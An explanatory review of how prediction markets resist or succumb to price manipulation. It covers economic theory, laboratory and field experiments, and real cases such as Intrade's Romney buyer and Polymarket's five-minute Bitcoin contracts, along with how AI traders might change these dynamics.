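In a prediction market where traders pay for contracts in full, the exchange has no reason to demand more money when the price moves against them. But a fund's clients may still withdraw their money after a paper loss. For example, if a fund buys No at 0.20 on a contract whose true probability is 50%, and a manipulator then raises the Yes price from 0.80 to 0.90, the fund's position loses half its market value, although its expected payoff is unchanged. A manipulator who knows that clients can withdraw has a reason to keep raising the price.

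Shleifer and Vishny acknowledge that withdrawals may come too late to matter, and that enough traders with secure capital could undo the effect. AI could help by letting clients check a losing trade themselves, since the argument depends on their inability to do so. But it could also make matters worse, because Shleifer and Vishny expect clients to react most strongly to losses at young funds, and most funds run by AI agents would be young. An owner who programs an agent to sell after a 30% loss also has the same effect as a nervous client who withdraws money, but the sale happens faster.

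### Waiting for other traders

*Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2002) shows that correction can be slow even when traders have enough capital between them. The manipulator in the earlier example offers to buy a million contracts at 0.90, and his opponents need $100,000 to exhaust the offer. If 20 traders have $10,000 each, any ten of them could do it, but they notice the wrong price at different times, and none knows whether she is the first or the last. If she trades early, she bears the cost of holding her position until nine others join her, but if she waits, the price may already have moved.

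In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, each trader who notices a pricing error waits before trading against it. The delay is longer when positions cost more to hold, when traders notice the error at more widely spread times, and when the people on the other side can absorb more trades. Larger errors shorten the delay, and traders correct a large enough error immediately. A smaller one can persist even after everyone has noticed it, because nobody can be sure that everyone else has. Public news can end the wait. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) explains that such news can move prices by more than its content justifies because it gives traders a signal to act together.

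AI probably helps most with this problem. Brunnermeier notes in lecture slides that if traders all become aware of a bubble at the same time, competition between them bursts it immediately. Programs that scan the same sources every few seconds come close to that condition. But the 2002 model also implies that traders gain by acting on information others use and ignoring what others ignore, even when the ignored information matters more. AI traders that predict one another's reactions well might all trade on a headline and neglect a court filing that nobody else seems to have read.

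### Who pays for research

The first three problems arise even when traders know the right price. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) considers the cost of finding it. If prices reflected all available information, traders would earn nothing from research and nobody would do it. But without research, prices would contain no information, and the first person to do some could profit. Prices must therefore stay inaccurate enough for traders to recover the cost of their research.

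In their model, traders can pay a cost c to learn something about an asset's value, or they can simply read the price. Random changes in supply prevent the price from revealing everything. When some traders choose each option, both must be equally attractive, which requires

(variance left after reading the price) / (variance left after research) = e^(2ac)

where a measures how much traders dislike risk. If ac is 0.05, someone who only reads the price has about 10.5% more remaining variance than a researcher. Cutting the cost of research by a factor of ten reduces the gap to 1%. The amount of noise doesn't appear in the formula, because extra noise attracts just enough research to offset it. A manipulator who acts as noise would therefore leave the price exactly as informative as before, a less favourable result than Hanson and Oprea's.

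The formula supports an optimistic view of AI. *How low-cost AI universal approximators reshape market efficiency* (2025) likewise hypothesises that cheap AI will force traders to meet higher standards of efficiency. Grossman and Stiglitz also argue that very cheap information makes markets thin, since people who all know the same thing have little reason to trade. These traders would still trade against a manipulator, but they would earn little from monitoring the market when no one was manipulating it.

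The paradox depends on assumptions about traders' preferences. *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* (2026) shows that research can remain profitable without noise if the risks traders take grow in proportion to their wealth. In that case, prices only partially reveal traders' information.

AI also makes it easier to copy other people's research. In the earlier example of an automated market maker with b = 100, suppose a program pays to learn that a contract priced at 0.50 should be at 0.60. Its expected profit from buying until the price gets there is $2.01. If a second program does no research but reacts when the price reaches 0.55 and buys the rest of the way, the first program's expected profit falls to $1.50 and the copier gets the other 51 cents. Research that costs $1.75 would then lose money, although it would have been worth doing without the copier.

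If AI cuts the cost of that research to 10 cents, the research becomes profitable again despite the copying. This applies to analysis of public documents, but much less to facts that someone has to collect by visiting a port or phoning a ministry. AI trading may weaken the market's ability to gather such facts.

*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) models traders who combine public records with private clues. When an AI can infer more from the public records, each clue changes its forecast less, so it trades less on the clue and less private information reaches the price. In one calculation, the precision with which prices reveal private information fell from 2.47 to 2.26 when advanced AI entered, and to 2.07 after traders retrained on the new prices. In another, wider use of advanced AI reduced what prices revealed beyond the best public analysis by about 13%.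 But it increased what less capable observers could learn from prices by about 36%, because prices now reflected analysis that those observers couldn't do themselves.

These numbers come from simulated asset markets, but a small test with language models gave a similar result. Shimao gave two models a company's past returns and a hypothetical private estimate of its earnings, and the newer model changed its forecast about 6% less than the older one. Galanis also cites a 2018 study by Weller, which found that algorithmic trading in financial markets can reduce information gathering. Prices in a market full of AI traders may therefore reflect public information very well but less of the private information held by a few people.

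### Prices weighted by wealth

The wealth-weighted price described earlier arises when all traders follow the Kelly rule, which means betting to maximise the long-run growth of their wealth. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, work out how such a market learns. A trader who believes the probability is p when the price is m spends a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of her wealth on Yes if p is above m, or (m − p)/m on No if p is below m.

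Suppose traders with 90% of the money believe an event has a 70% chance, and dissenters with the other 10% believe it has a 50% chance. If they all bet by the Kelly rule, the price is 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.68. If the dissenters are right, the price is 0.18 too high, but they have already staked 26% of their wealth, the most the rule allows. The majority stakes only 6%.

The price improves over time because accurate traders get richer. After each question, a trader's wealth is multiplied by the probability she gave to the actual outcome, divided by the market's probability for it. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that this is exactly how Bayes' rule would update the credibility of competing forecasters. Relative to the majority's wealth, the dissenters' wealth is multiplied by 0.5/0.7 if the event happens and by 0.5/0.3 if it doesn't. When each outcome has a 50% chance, the average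 change in the logarithm of this ratio is

½ ln(0.5/0.7) + ½ ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.087

The majority starts with nine times as much money, so the dissenters need a total gain of ln 9, or 2.197. At 0.087 per question, that takes about 25 independent questions, assuming both groups make the same forecasts each time. Luck can still leave the dissenters behind after 25 questions. They are ahead only if at least 13 of the events did not happen, which has exactly a 50% chance.

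Even when the two groups have equal wealth, the price is 0.60, which is still off by 0.10. It takes about 25 more questions for the dissenters to hold 90% of the money and bring the price to 0.52. Sports markets can settle 50 questions in a weekend. A policy market that settles four independent questions a year would take more than 12 years to settle that many, and questions that all depend on one economic forecast are not independent.

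Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove a bound that holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary. They measure error by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. The market's total log loss exceeds any trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's initial share of the wealth. For the dissenters, who start with 10%, the limit is 2.30. Over 1,000 questions, that is a negligible 0.002 per question, but over ten questions it allows an average excess of 0.23, more than three times the expected excess from pricing a 50% event at 0.68.

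The guarantee assumes that nobody adds money from outside. A manipulator who replaces his losses after every question can keep his influence indefinitely. Accurate AI traders can also bring in outside money, including profits from fast-settling contracts, which could correct slow markets much sooner than the calculation suggests. But a trader that prices football matches well may price the effects of a tariff badly, and the market gives its money the same weight regardless of where it was earned.

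### One trader with a large share of the money

In the election simulation by Smart and colleagues, 100 ordinary traders and a rich one traded over 100 steps. The rich trader kept a fixed valuation that was too high.

The trader who overvalued the contract by 0.10 needed about 40% of the capital to cause a noticeable error, but a trader who makes a larger mistake needs less. The distortion in the price equals the trader's share of capital times his error, so 40% of the capital moves the price by 0.04 in the first case. A trader with only 20% of the capital who acted as if a 50% event were certain would move it by 0.10.

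Smart and colleagues' equations imply that such a distortion lasts as long as the rich trader keeps both his valuation and his share of the capital, although Smart and colleagues call it temporary. After that, the speed of recovery depends on herding, meaning how much weight the other traders give to the current price when they form their own valuations. Suppose each step closes a tenth of the gap between the price and the traders' average valuation, and traders give their previous view 30% weight before allowing for the price. Half of a one-off error then disappears in about 7 steps without herding, 18 if traders give the price 50% weight, and about 105 if they give it 90%. A step has no fixed length in real time, so these numbers show only how strongly herding slows the correction.

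In the simulations, moderate herding made little difference to recovery, while complete herding slowed it and made the price oscillate. Stubbornness did little harm until traders gave their old views more than about 80% weight. Stubborn traders who were right before the manipulation can even help, because a false price doesn't change their minds, but they do harm when the truth changes and they fail to notice.

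Herding also makes a distortion larger while the rich trader is still active. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a trader who bets half the Kelly amount behaves like one who moves her belief halfway to the market price. If a manipulator has 30% of the money and everyone else bets half the Kelly amount, his weight in the price rises from 30% to 46%. Many developers would consider such caution sensible in an AI trader, and it may well be sensible for any single trader. But if most AI traders are this cautious, a manipulator needs much less money to move the price.

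The simulated rich trader is mistaken and has no outside stake in the price, so the model can't show how much a manipulator would spend to keep a price wrong. Position limits restrict that spending. Smart and colleagues note that much of the evidence for prediction markets' accuracy comes from exchanges that capped each trader at a few thousand dollars or less per market. In 2024, Kalshi advertised election trades of up to $7 million per contract for individuals and $100 million for institutions. Higher limits let well-informed traders commit more money to correcting a price, but they also let a manipulator spend more to distort it, and he doesn't need to earn a return on that money.

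## Experiments on manipulation with human traders

It is hard to tell from trading records whether a manipulator succeeded, because nobody knows what the price would have been otherwise. Some experimenters find out by paying a few participants to distort a price and comparing the result with a market without them. Others distort prices on real exchanges themselves, choosing the direction at random.

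### Paying traders to distort a price

In *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006), Hanson, Oprea and Porter had participants trade an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half the traders were told one of the two amounts it would not pay, and the other half were told the other, so together they had enough information to identify the correct amount. In some markets, a few traders also received a bonus that rose with the median price. These manipulators bid higher, but prices stayed just as accurate because the other traders adjusted for the inflated bids.

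Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, point out that everyone knew which way the manipulators wanted to push. Hanson and Oprea's model also predicts that manipulation fails in that case, since traders can discount a push they expect. Each manipulator also had a reason to leave the work to the others, because all of them gained from a higher median but whoever overpaid bore the loss alone.

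*Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (Oprea, Porter and colleagues, 2008) added observers who could watch the market but not trade. The asset was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader saw a private signal that was right two thirds of the time. The observers saw no signals and earned a fixed payment for guessing the value correctly. The manipulators had a common target value, chosen without regard to the true one, and their bonus grew with the share of observers who guessed that target. They tried to move prices but did not make the observers' forecasts less accurate. Prices reflected only part of what the traders knew but still helped observers do better than chance.

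Deck and colleagues used the same kind of signals. With eight traders, if n of the signals point to 100, the odds that the asset is worth 100 are 2^(2n − 8) to 1. Five such signals give odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%, so the experimenters could compare each price with the correct probability. They gave the manipulator large advantages over the other traders. Each trader had 300 units of cash, while the manipulator had 1,200, a third of all the money in the market, and knew the asset's true value. Her trading profits and losses did not affect her pay. She earned up to $12.50 a round, depending on how much money a group of forecasters put on the wrong outcome.

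Without manipulators, the correlation between average prices and the correct probabilities was 0.69. In a session with 50% more cash but no manipulator, it was 0.59, so extra money alone did little harm. In the session with manipulators, it fell to 0.02. Inexperienced forecasters who watched that market made forecasts that had a correlation of −0.51 with the truth, so they did worse than if they had ignored it. The manipulators also made trading profits in almost 70% of their rounds, probably because they knew what the asset was worth.

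The list of standing offers remained somewhat informative. Manipulators took part in 57% of trades but placed only 22% of the bids and offers. The five most successful forecasters followed the balance of offers to buy and sell, while the five least successful followed the price. However, a manipulator who expected people to watch the list could post misleading offers too. Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each kind, so their result depends on the habits of four manipulators and eight ordinary traders.

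In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan gave manipulators fewer advantages. Eight traders bought and sold three contracts, each paying out in a different one of three possible states. Four traders could rule out one of the two false states, and the other four could rule out the other. Four managers looked at the transaction prices and voted on a policy. The policy that matched the true state paid each manager 400 units, a wrong policy cost her 400, and doing nothing paid 100. A manager should therefore act only if she puts the chance p of some state above 62.5%, because only then does her expected payoff from acting, 400p − 400(1 − p), exceed 100.

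In some rounds, two of the eight traders were manipulators. They kept their trading gains and losses and received another 1,000 units if the managers chose the policy for the state the manipulators knew to be false. Without manipulators, the contract for the true state had the highest closing price in over 90% of markets. With them, this fell to 75% when everyone knew that manipulators were present, and to 68% when the other traders knew only that there was a 50% chance of manipulators being present. The manipulators usually made the prices less informative, but they didn't usually make the false state look most likely. This earned them an average of 605 units in the first case and 667 in the second, compared with the 250 they would have earned by doing nothing while the managers chose correctly.

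The managers' distrust added to the damage. If they had always followed the highest price, they would have averaged about 200 units a round when prices were right 75% of the time and 144 when prices were right 68% of the time. Instead, they often ignored the market or voted against it, and averaged less than the 100 units they could have had by doing nothing. Even in markets without manipulators, managers who suspected manipulation gave up 37% of what they could have gained.

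*Aggregation and Dissemination of Information in Experimental Asset Markets* (Veiga and Vorsatz, 2008) tested a simpler manipulator, a robot with no information about the asset's value. It bought 10 of the 48 shares early in each round and sold them later. The experiment combined three possible asset values with three ways of distributing information among twelve traders, which gave nine cases. The robot never significantly changed the final price. In one case, where the asset was worth only 125 and four traders knew this for certain, it raised the average price from 234 to 303 (p = 0.046).

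Nine independent tests would produce at least one result that strong by luck about 35% of the time. But Veiga and Vorsatz had seen the same pattern in an earlier experiment, where the robot raised the final price by buying ten shares in a market half the size. Some uninformed traders mistook its purchases for an insider's and bought too, which raised the price further. In the later experiment, the robot earned between 1,391 and 1,502 units a round, slightly more than the 1,367 a trader could expect from not trading.

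These experiments differ mainly in what the manipulators knew and how much they could gain outside the market. In the two experiments where manipulation failed, the manipulators' goal was unrelated to the asset's true value, so they sometimes pushed the price toward the truth. Deck and colleagues' manipulators knew the truth and earned money only by hiding it. Choo and colleagues' manipulators knew one state that was false and could gain a lot by promoting it. Their cash and contracts were worth 250 units at the start of a round, but the managers' vote could change their earnings by 1,400. They also bore their own trading losses, so manipulation can evidently succeed even when it costs the manipulator money. These results match the theory, in which an uninformed manipulator can improve accuracy but an informed one with an outside stake can destroy information.

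### Racetracks and the Iowa markets

Laboratory markets last a few minutes and have a dozen or so participants, mostly students. Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, instead tested manipulation at racetracks by placing large bets and cancelling them before the race. A racetrack pools all the bets and divides the money among the winners, so a large bet on a horse visibly shortens its odds. Camerer compared each horse he bet on with another that had similar odds beforehand. According to his 1996 working paper, he made $500 bets at a large track, then replicated the result with $1,000 bets at a smaller one.

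The bets drew slightly more money to the chosen horses, but the net effect was close to zero and statistically insignificant. Camerer suggests that some bettors took the large bets as information and others did not. Rasooly and Rozzi note that Camerer cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes and their effect vanished within about 20. But cancelling a bet automatically restores most of the old odds, so the experiment tested whether other people would follow a large bet and provides little evidence on whether they would correct one that stayed in place.

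For *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (2006), Rhode and Strumpf placed bets on the Iowa Electronic Markets during the 2000 US presidential campaign and left their money in the market. One of them made 11 planned trades, choosing the side by a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index. Four of the trades involved two contracts, one on which candidate would win the most votes and one that paid according to a candidate's share of the vote, so there were 15 bets. These totaled $3,116, or about 2% of all the money traded in those markets.

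A typical trade put $240 into the contract on the winner, equal to 28% of an average day's volume. Most of the trades took place late in the evening, when few people were watching. On average, the trades raised prices by about 4% in the first half hour. Other traders undid half of this increase within two hours and all of it within twelve.

When Rhode and Strumpf traded in only one of the two contracts, the other hardly moved. Real news about the election should have moved both, so traders apparently did not treat the purchase as news. When they traded in both, the effect lasted about a day. The effects of trades in the second half of the campaign also lasted about a day, even though the market was larger by then. Election news kept moving the prices in the meantime, and with only a handful of trades to compare, a small lasting effect would have been almost impossible to detect.

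### Small pushes in 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger experiment on Manifold, a site where users write their own questions and trade in a play currency. At the time, users could convert 100 units into a one-dollar charity donation. The site had about 10,000 active users, and its prices had a good record. For example, events priced near 40% had happened about 40% of the time.

Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly divided 817 markets into three groups. They made one trade in each market in the first two groups, buying enough Yes shares to raise the price by 5 percentage points in the first group and enough No shares to lower it by 5 points in the second. They left the third group alone. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days. If other traders fully corrected the price changes, the 10-point gap between the first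 two groups would disappear.

| Time since the push | Gap in points | 95% interval | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 | 6.6 to 8.4 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 5.1 to 8.6 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 2.9 to 8.2 | 44% |

Reversion, the share of a push that later trading undoes, was 25% in the first week and rose by only another 6 percentage points over the next three weeks. At day 60 it was 41%, excluding the 46 markets that had settled by then, because a small trade can't affect the price of a settled contract. The later estimates are imprecise because ordinary news moves prices more as time passes, so it is unclear whether correction had stopped by then or was continuing slowly.

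The remaining errors were small. If the original price was right, leaving it 3.7 points off adds only about 0.0014 to the expected Brier score, which someone checking the site's average accuracy would never notice. But a 3.7-point error could easily change the decision of an organisation that plans to act once a price passes 50%.

Rasooly and Rozzi also compared different types of market after one week:

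| Market characteristic | Reversion if high or present | Reversion if low or absent | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% | 0.056 |
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.041 |
| Total trading volume | 31% | 19% | 0.191 |
| Number of comments | 31% | 16% | 0.071 |
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% | 0.096 |

Metaculus is a forecasting site where people submit probabilities instead of trading. Manifold users who looked there could see an estimate that the push had not affected. Only about 76 of the 817 markets had a matching Metaculus question, so the 47% figure is rough.

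All five differences are in the direction Rasooly and Rozzi predicted, but only one is statistically significant at the 5% level. The five results are not independent, because markets with many traders also tend to have more volume and more comments. Nobody assigned these characteristics at random, so something else about busy markets might explain the faster correction. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders (56 on average), reversion after a week was only 37%.

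Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency users could exchange for dollars. This time they moved prices up or down by 4 points, so the gap between the two groups started at 8 points. It fell to 5.9 points after a day and 4.6 after six days, a reversion of 42%. The 95% interval for the six-day gap runs from about 1.8 to 7.5 points, so the experiment can't establish whether prices correct faster with real money than with play money. The real-money markets were also busier than the average market in the main experiment, which could by itself account for a difference.

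Differences in market size and outside information may help explain why these results differ from those of the Iowa experiment. The Iowa markets had about a thousand active investors, and everyone could consult opinion polls. The average Manifold market had 27 traders at the time of the manipulation, and many of the questions had no outside forecast.

### Traders who take the price as evidence

In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, a push to the price can last for two reasons. One is that correcting it exposes other traders to risk. The simulated market has 11 traders with 100 units of money each, and their beliefs about the event are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. An automated market maker sets the price, which starts at 0.50, and an outsider has to spend about 106 units to raise it to 0.55. To bring the price back to 0.50, the traders would have to hold more No shares than they wanted at that price.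 They accept the extra risk only if No is cheap enough, so part of the error remains. On average, they undo 40% of the push, or 82% when there are 61 of them.

The other reason is that traders may learn from the price itself. In the model, a trader's adjusted belief is

λ × price + (1 − λ) × her own belief

where λ is the weight she gives to the price. Suppose her own belief is 0.50 and the push has raised the price to 0.55. If λ is 0.8, her adjusted belief is 0.54, so she sees an error of only one point. The model's long-run results show how much this matters:

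| Weight on the price (λ) | Error she sees after a 5-point push | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 points | 40% |
| 0.2 | 4 points | 37% |
| 0.4 | 3 points | 33% |
| 0.6 | 2 points | 26% |
| 0.8 | 1 point | 16% |
| 1 | none | 0% |

When λ is 1, every trader believes whatever the current price implies. Nobody sees a profit in trading, so the price stays where it was pushed. In Smart and colleagues' simulation, following the price mostly delayed the correction, because every trader kept receiving new and fairly accurate signals. Rasooly and Rozzi's simulated traders receive no new information after the push, which is closer to what happens on an obscure question with little news.

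A single trader can reasonably give the price a lot of weight. Suppose that nine out of ten unexplained 5-point rises reflect real information and one is a manipulator's push. A trader who sees the price go from 0.50 to 0.55 should then estimate the probability at 0.545, which gives her almost no reason to trade. She will be right most of the time, but when the rise is a manipulator's push, her trust in the price helps the manipulator.

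AI traders that treat the price as evidence do more damage if they trade only when the price differs from their estimate by a minimum amount. A program that requires a gap of more than two points would not trade against a 5-point push if it gave the price a weight of 0.6 or more, because its estimate would move to within two points of the new price. Even many programs with such a rule could leave the false price uncorrected.

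Adding traders of this kind would not make a market harder to manipulate. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, if 50 of 61 traders adopted the price completely, they would hold no shares, and the other 11 would do all the correcting. If those 11 had the same spread of beliefs as before, they would undo 40% of the push in the long run instead of 82%. The number of traders would then be a poor guide to how well a market resists manipulation.

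An AI trader can protect itself from manipulation by checking other sources. Markets that also appeared on Metaculus corrected faster, which suggests that this helps. But the other source has to be independent, because if it is another market, a manipulator can push both prices. In the Iowa experiment, the price effects of trades that involved both contracts lasted longer, perhaps because each price seemed to confirm the other.

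### How far the Manifold results apply

To stretch their budget, Rasooly and Rozzi excluded from the main experiment any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move by 5 percentage points. Correcting such a small push earns very little. Under the pricing rule in their model, if 0.50 was right, a manipulator who pushes the price to 0.55 loses about 4.8% of what he spends, on average. Someone who reverses a $2 push can therefore expect to gain about 10 cents on an outlay of about $1.80, so it isn't surprising that many people didn't bother.

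The real-money pushes cost $15.72 on average and at most $175. By the same calculation, a trader who reversed the average push stood to gain about 60 cents. Neither experiment therefore tests how traders respond when they can earn thousands of dollars by correcting a price, the situation in which the self-correction argument is strongest. Cheap AI analysis could make even these small corrections worthwhile.

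However, bots that looked for pricing errors already did a large share of the trading on Manifold, and the pushes lasted anyway. A bot can easily detect that two related prices are inconsistent, but to reverse most of these pushes it needed its own estimate of the probability. Probably few bots could research a question well in early 2024, so the experiment is weak evidence about AI traders that can.

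A 5-point price change looks like the effect of ordinary news, but Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a much larger one would seem less believable and disappear faster. They also expect a push of a given size to last longer in a market with more money in it, because it would cost traders more to undo and an expensive purchase might look better informed. But that prediction depends on how much money the other traders have. A large market also attracts more capital and offers a larger reward for correcting the price, and both should speed up the correction. Nobody has run this experiment in a market where a push costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

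A determined manipulator could probably distort prices more than the experimenters did. Rasooly and Rozzi made only one trade in each market, always of the same size, so they think their results understate the danger. Someone trying to keep a price high could trade again whenever it fell and vary the amounts to avoid suspicion. They also suggest that a manipulator might shift prices by posting persuasive comments on a market's page. Language models make such comments easy to write, and a trader who has just seen the price rise may believe the comments explain why.

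## Manipulation attempts in real markets

Unlike the experimenters, researchers studying a real attempt have to guess the trader's motive and what the price would have been without the suspicious trades. They usually estimate that price from the price just before the trades or the price of the same contract on another exchange. The first can mislead because news may have arrived at the same time as the trades, and the second because prices on two exchanges can differ without manipulation.

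The known cases are also a biased sample. Newspapers report on a trader who lowers a price by 40 points in three minutes, but they would probably miss one who raises it by two points a day for a fortnight while the news also favours a rise. The failure of most known attempts is therefore weak evidence about how often manipulation succeeds.

### Election bets from 1880 to 2004

New Yorkers bet openly on elections between 1880 and 1944, often in the financial district and under their own names. In 1916 they bet $158 million in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent, according to Rhode and Strumpf. Party politicians also bet, and some of their bets clearly didn't reflect a belief about who would win. In 1900 Richard Croker, who led the city's Democratic machine, made well-publicised bets on William Jennings Bryan out of party loyalty, although Croker did not favour Bryan.

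Rhode and Strumpf found 46 newspaper allegations of foul play in these markets. Nineteen were of outright manipulation, and the rest were of sham bets between confederates or offers that the bettor withdrew when someone accepted. In presidential races, the Democrat's price fell by about 2 points on the day of an alleged Republican attack and recovered the next day. Alleged Democratic attacks raised it by about 12 points over two days, and then it fell back sharply. With state and city races included, the effect of Democratic attacks was smaller but still visible after five days. Half of the alleged manipulations came within the last four days of a campaign, so a five-day distortion could easily outlast the vote.

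These are accusations, and reporters were probably more likely to make them after an unusual jump in the odds. Such jumps tend to fade whatever their cause. The motive is also usually unknown, since a party's supporters often do believe their candidate will win.

The trades are better documented for the 2004 presidential market on TradeSports, an online exchange based in Dublin. On 15 October, one investor's sales lowered the price of George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 in about three minutes. Five minutes after the sales began, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. The effect of an attack in September, which lowered the price by 13 points, took about 45 minutes to wear off.

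The October attack may have succeeded despite the quick recovery. The investor put in about $20,000, and would have lost a little over 10% of it if he had bought the contracts back immediately. The *Wall Street Journal* covered the episode, and Rhode and Strumpf point out that a full-page advertisement in that newspaper cost $200,000. Nobody established whether he wanted publicity for Bush's supposed weakness, but if he did, he got it very cheaply.

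The evidence of intent is more direct in the 1999 Berlin state election. An email on a mailing list for members of the Free Democrats, a small liberal party, urged them to buy the party's contracts on a market that a Berlin newspaper followed daily. German parties generally need 5% of the vote to enter a parliament, so a price above that level could persuade supporters that they would not waste their votes. One subscriber forwarded the email to the market's organisers. Trading then rose in every party's contracts, so it is unclear from the volume how many members followed the advice. The party won 2.2% of the vote. Such markets usually cap each person's stake, which makes many small buyers more useful to a manipulator than one rich one. Someone who controlled several hundred AI traders under different names could now attempt this without recruiting other people.

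### The Romney buyer on Intrade

One trader lost almost $6.9 million betting on Mitt Romney in the 2012 presidential market on Intrade, the successor to TradeSports. For *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, Rothschild and Sethi (2015) obtained every transaction in that market, with account numbers but no names. The trader supplied about a quarter of all the money bet on Romney over two years, and a third of the money bet on him in the final two weeks.

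He traded largely through standing offers. On the afternoon of election day, the order book held bids for more than 40,000 Romney contracts at prices of 28 to 30, and offers to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 to 71. Each contract paid $10, and prices were quoted as percentages of that amount.

From 7:30 that evening, good news for Obama raised his price on Betfair, a larger exchange in Britain, while his price on Intrade stayed near 70. Clearing the offers on Intrade would have taken over $100,000, and customers could not send money to the exchange at short notice. The trader spent more than $375,000 in 90 minutes to hold the price. When he stopped at about nine o'clock, Obama's Intrade price quickly jumped to the Betfair level. When he resumed about an hour later, a gap opened again. Of these cases, this one comes closest to providing the missing comparison, because the distortion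 started and stopped with one person's orders.

The smaller gap before that evening is harder to explain. For months, Obama's price had been 5 to 10 points higher on Betfair than on Intrade. Suppose it was 77 on Betfair and 70 on Intrade. For each dollar of payout, a trader could have bet on Obama for 70 cents on Intrade and against him for 23 cents on Betfair. The two bets would have cost 93 cents and one was certain to pay a dollar, so she would have gained 7 cents if Obama won. If Romney won, Betfair's commission of up to 5% of winnings could have cut her gain to about 3 cents. She would also have had to fund both accounts in full and convert dollars into pounds. Too few people made this trade to close the gap. Intrade's customers may also have thought Romney more likely to win than Betfair's customers did.

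A trading program exploited price inconsistencies within Intrade. It traded almost 4 million contracts, more than any other account, with less than $10,000 at risk, and made about $62,000. As with the bots on Manifold, such trades keep related prices consistent but can't correct prices that add up to 100 but are wrong, such as Obama at 70 and Romney at 30 when the right prices are 80 and 20.

Rothschild and Sethi think the most plausible explanation is that the Romney buyer wanted to make the race look close, to support donations, campaign morale and turnout. He wasn't exploiting the price gap with Betfair, because he was buying Romney on the more expensive exchange. He probably wasn't hedging shares, since the stock market moved modestly in the wrong direction for that during the first debate and on election night. He may have sincerely thought Romney was a good bet and found Betfair too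 troublesome to use, but a sincere bettor has little reason to leave huge offers standing while results come in, because anyone with fresher news can trade against them.

They doubt that he achieved this, because people noticed the strange order book and posted pictures of it that afternoon. But another version of the paper, by Rothschild and Sethi, calls the episode a "sustained and modestly successful attempt at manipulation". Both descriptions are fair, because the market's forecasts were good over the whole campaign but its price was badly wrong for about 90 minutes on election night.

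### The French trader on Polymarket

In October 2024, a French trader who called himself Théo held bets of more than $30 million on Donald Trump through several Polymarket accounts. Trump's price rose from about 50% to more than 60% during the month, while most poll-based forecasts stayed close to even. Many observers suspected manipulation. Polymarket investigated and said it had found none.

Théo told the *Wall Street Journal* that he was betting for profit. He thought the polls were missing Trump voters, and he paid for surveys that asked people how they expected their neighbours to vote. He also said he had opened extra accounts because sellers backed away when they saw his first one buying. A trader who wants a lower price would hide his buying in this way, but the Intrade buyer put his offers where everyone could see them and left them there when the price reached them.

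Théo won about $85 million, but one win is weak evidence that the higher price was right. Suppose the market would have given Trump a 50% chance without Théo's bets and gave him 65% with them. Trump's victory then multiplies the odds that 65% was the right estimate, rather than 50%, by only 1.3. Part of the rise may also have come from other traders who reached the same view or copied his.

A rich trader who is honestly mistaken can also make a market's price misleading, as in Smart and colleagues' simulation. An AI system that manages a very large fund could have the same effect if it misjudged an election.

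### Five-minute Bitcoin contracts

In all these cases, the trader had little or no control over what the contract paid. Polymarket gave traders some control in February 2026, when it opened a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute period is at least as high as at the start. The contract took both prices from single readings of a feed that combines prices from many exchanges. Arbitrage keeps the prices on those exchanges within a few hundredths of a percent of each other, so a trader who moves the price on Binance, the largest of them, soon moves the feed too.

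Suppose that with ten seconds left, Bitcoin is 0.03% below its starting price and the contract costs 8 cents. A trader buys 20,000 contracts for $1,600 and then buys $1 million of Bitcoin, which lifts its price by 0.04%. If he overpays by 0.02% on average and the price then falls back, he loses about $200 on the Bitcoin. The contracts pay $20,000 if he succeeds, so he breaks even before fees if this works 9% of the time.

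Someone who spots the manipulator can make money by selling Bitcoin at the inflated price. The price does correct, as expected under the self-correction argument, but usually just after the contract has settled. Traders who bet against the manipulator on Polymarket because they correctly thought the contract was worth little lose their money.

Dai and colleagues looked for such pushes in the contract's first eight weeks. Relative to the rest of the period, net buying or selling on Binance in the last ten seconds was about 50% higher than before the contract existed. The increase was 3.9 times as large in periods whose outcome was still close to even as in other periods. A price move caused by news would last, but in the close periods about a quarter of the final move reversed within ten seconds, compared with a tenth in the others.

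They then tried to identify the people responsible. For each period, they divided the size of the net order flow on Binance in the final ten seconds by its typical size in the same period. They labelled the tenth of periods with the highest ratios, 1,613 of 16,073, as manipulated. They counted a Polymarket wallet as a manipulator if it had traded in at least five of these periods and made at least $2,000 in them overall. Of 243,155 wallets, 821 met both criteria.

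| Group | Profit in manipulated periods | Profit in other periods |
|---|---|---|
| 821 manipulators | $8.22 million | $0.09 million |
| 227 market makers | −$0.62 million | $3.11 million |
| 242,107 other wallets | −$7.61 million | −$3.20 million |

The ordinary traders did lose money, but the first group's profits partly reflect how it was defined, since only profitable wallets were included. Dai and colleagues also had no record of who placed the orders on Binance, so a fast program that only detected the pushes and bought the winning side would count as a manipulator too.

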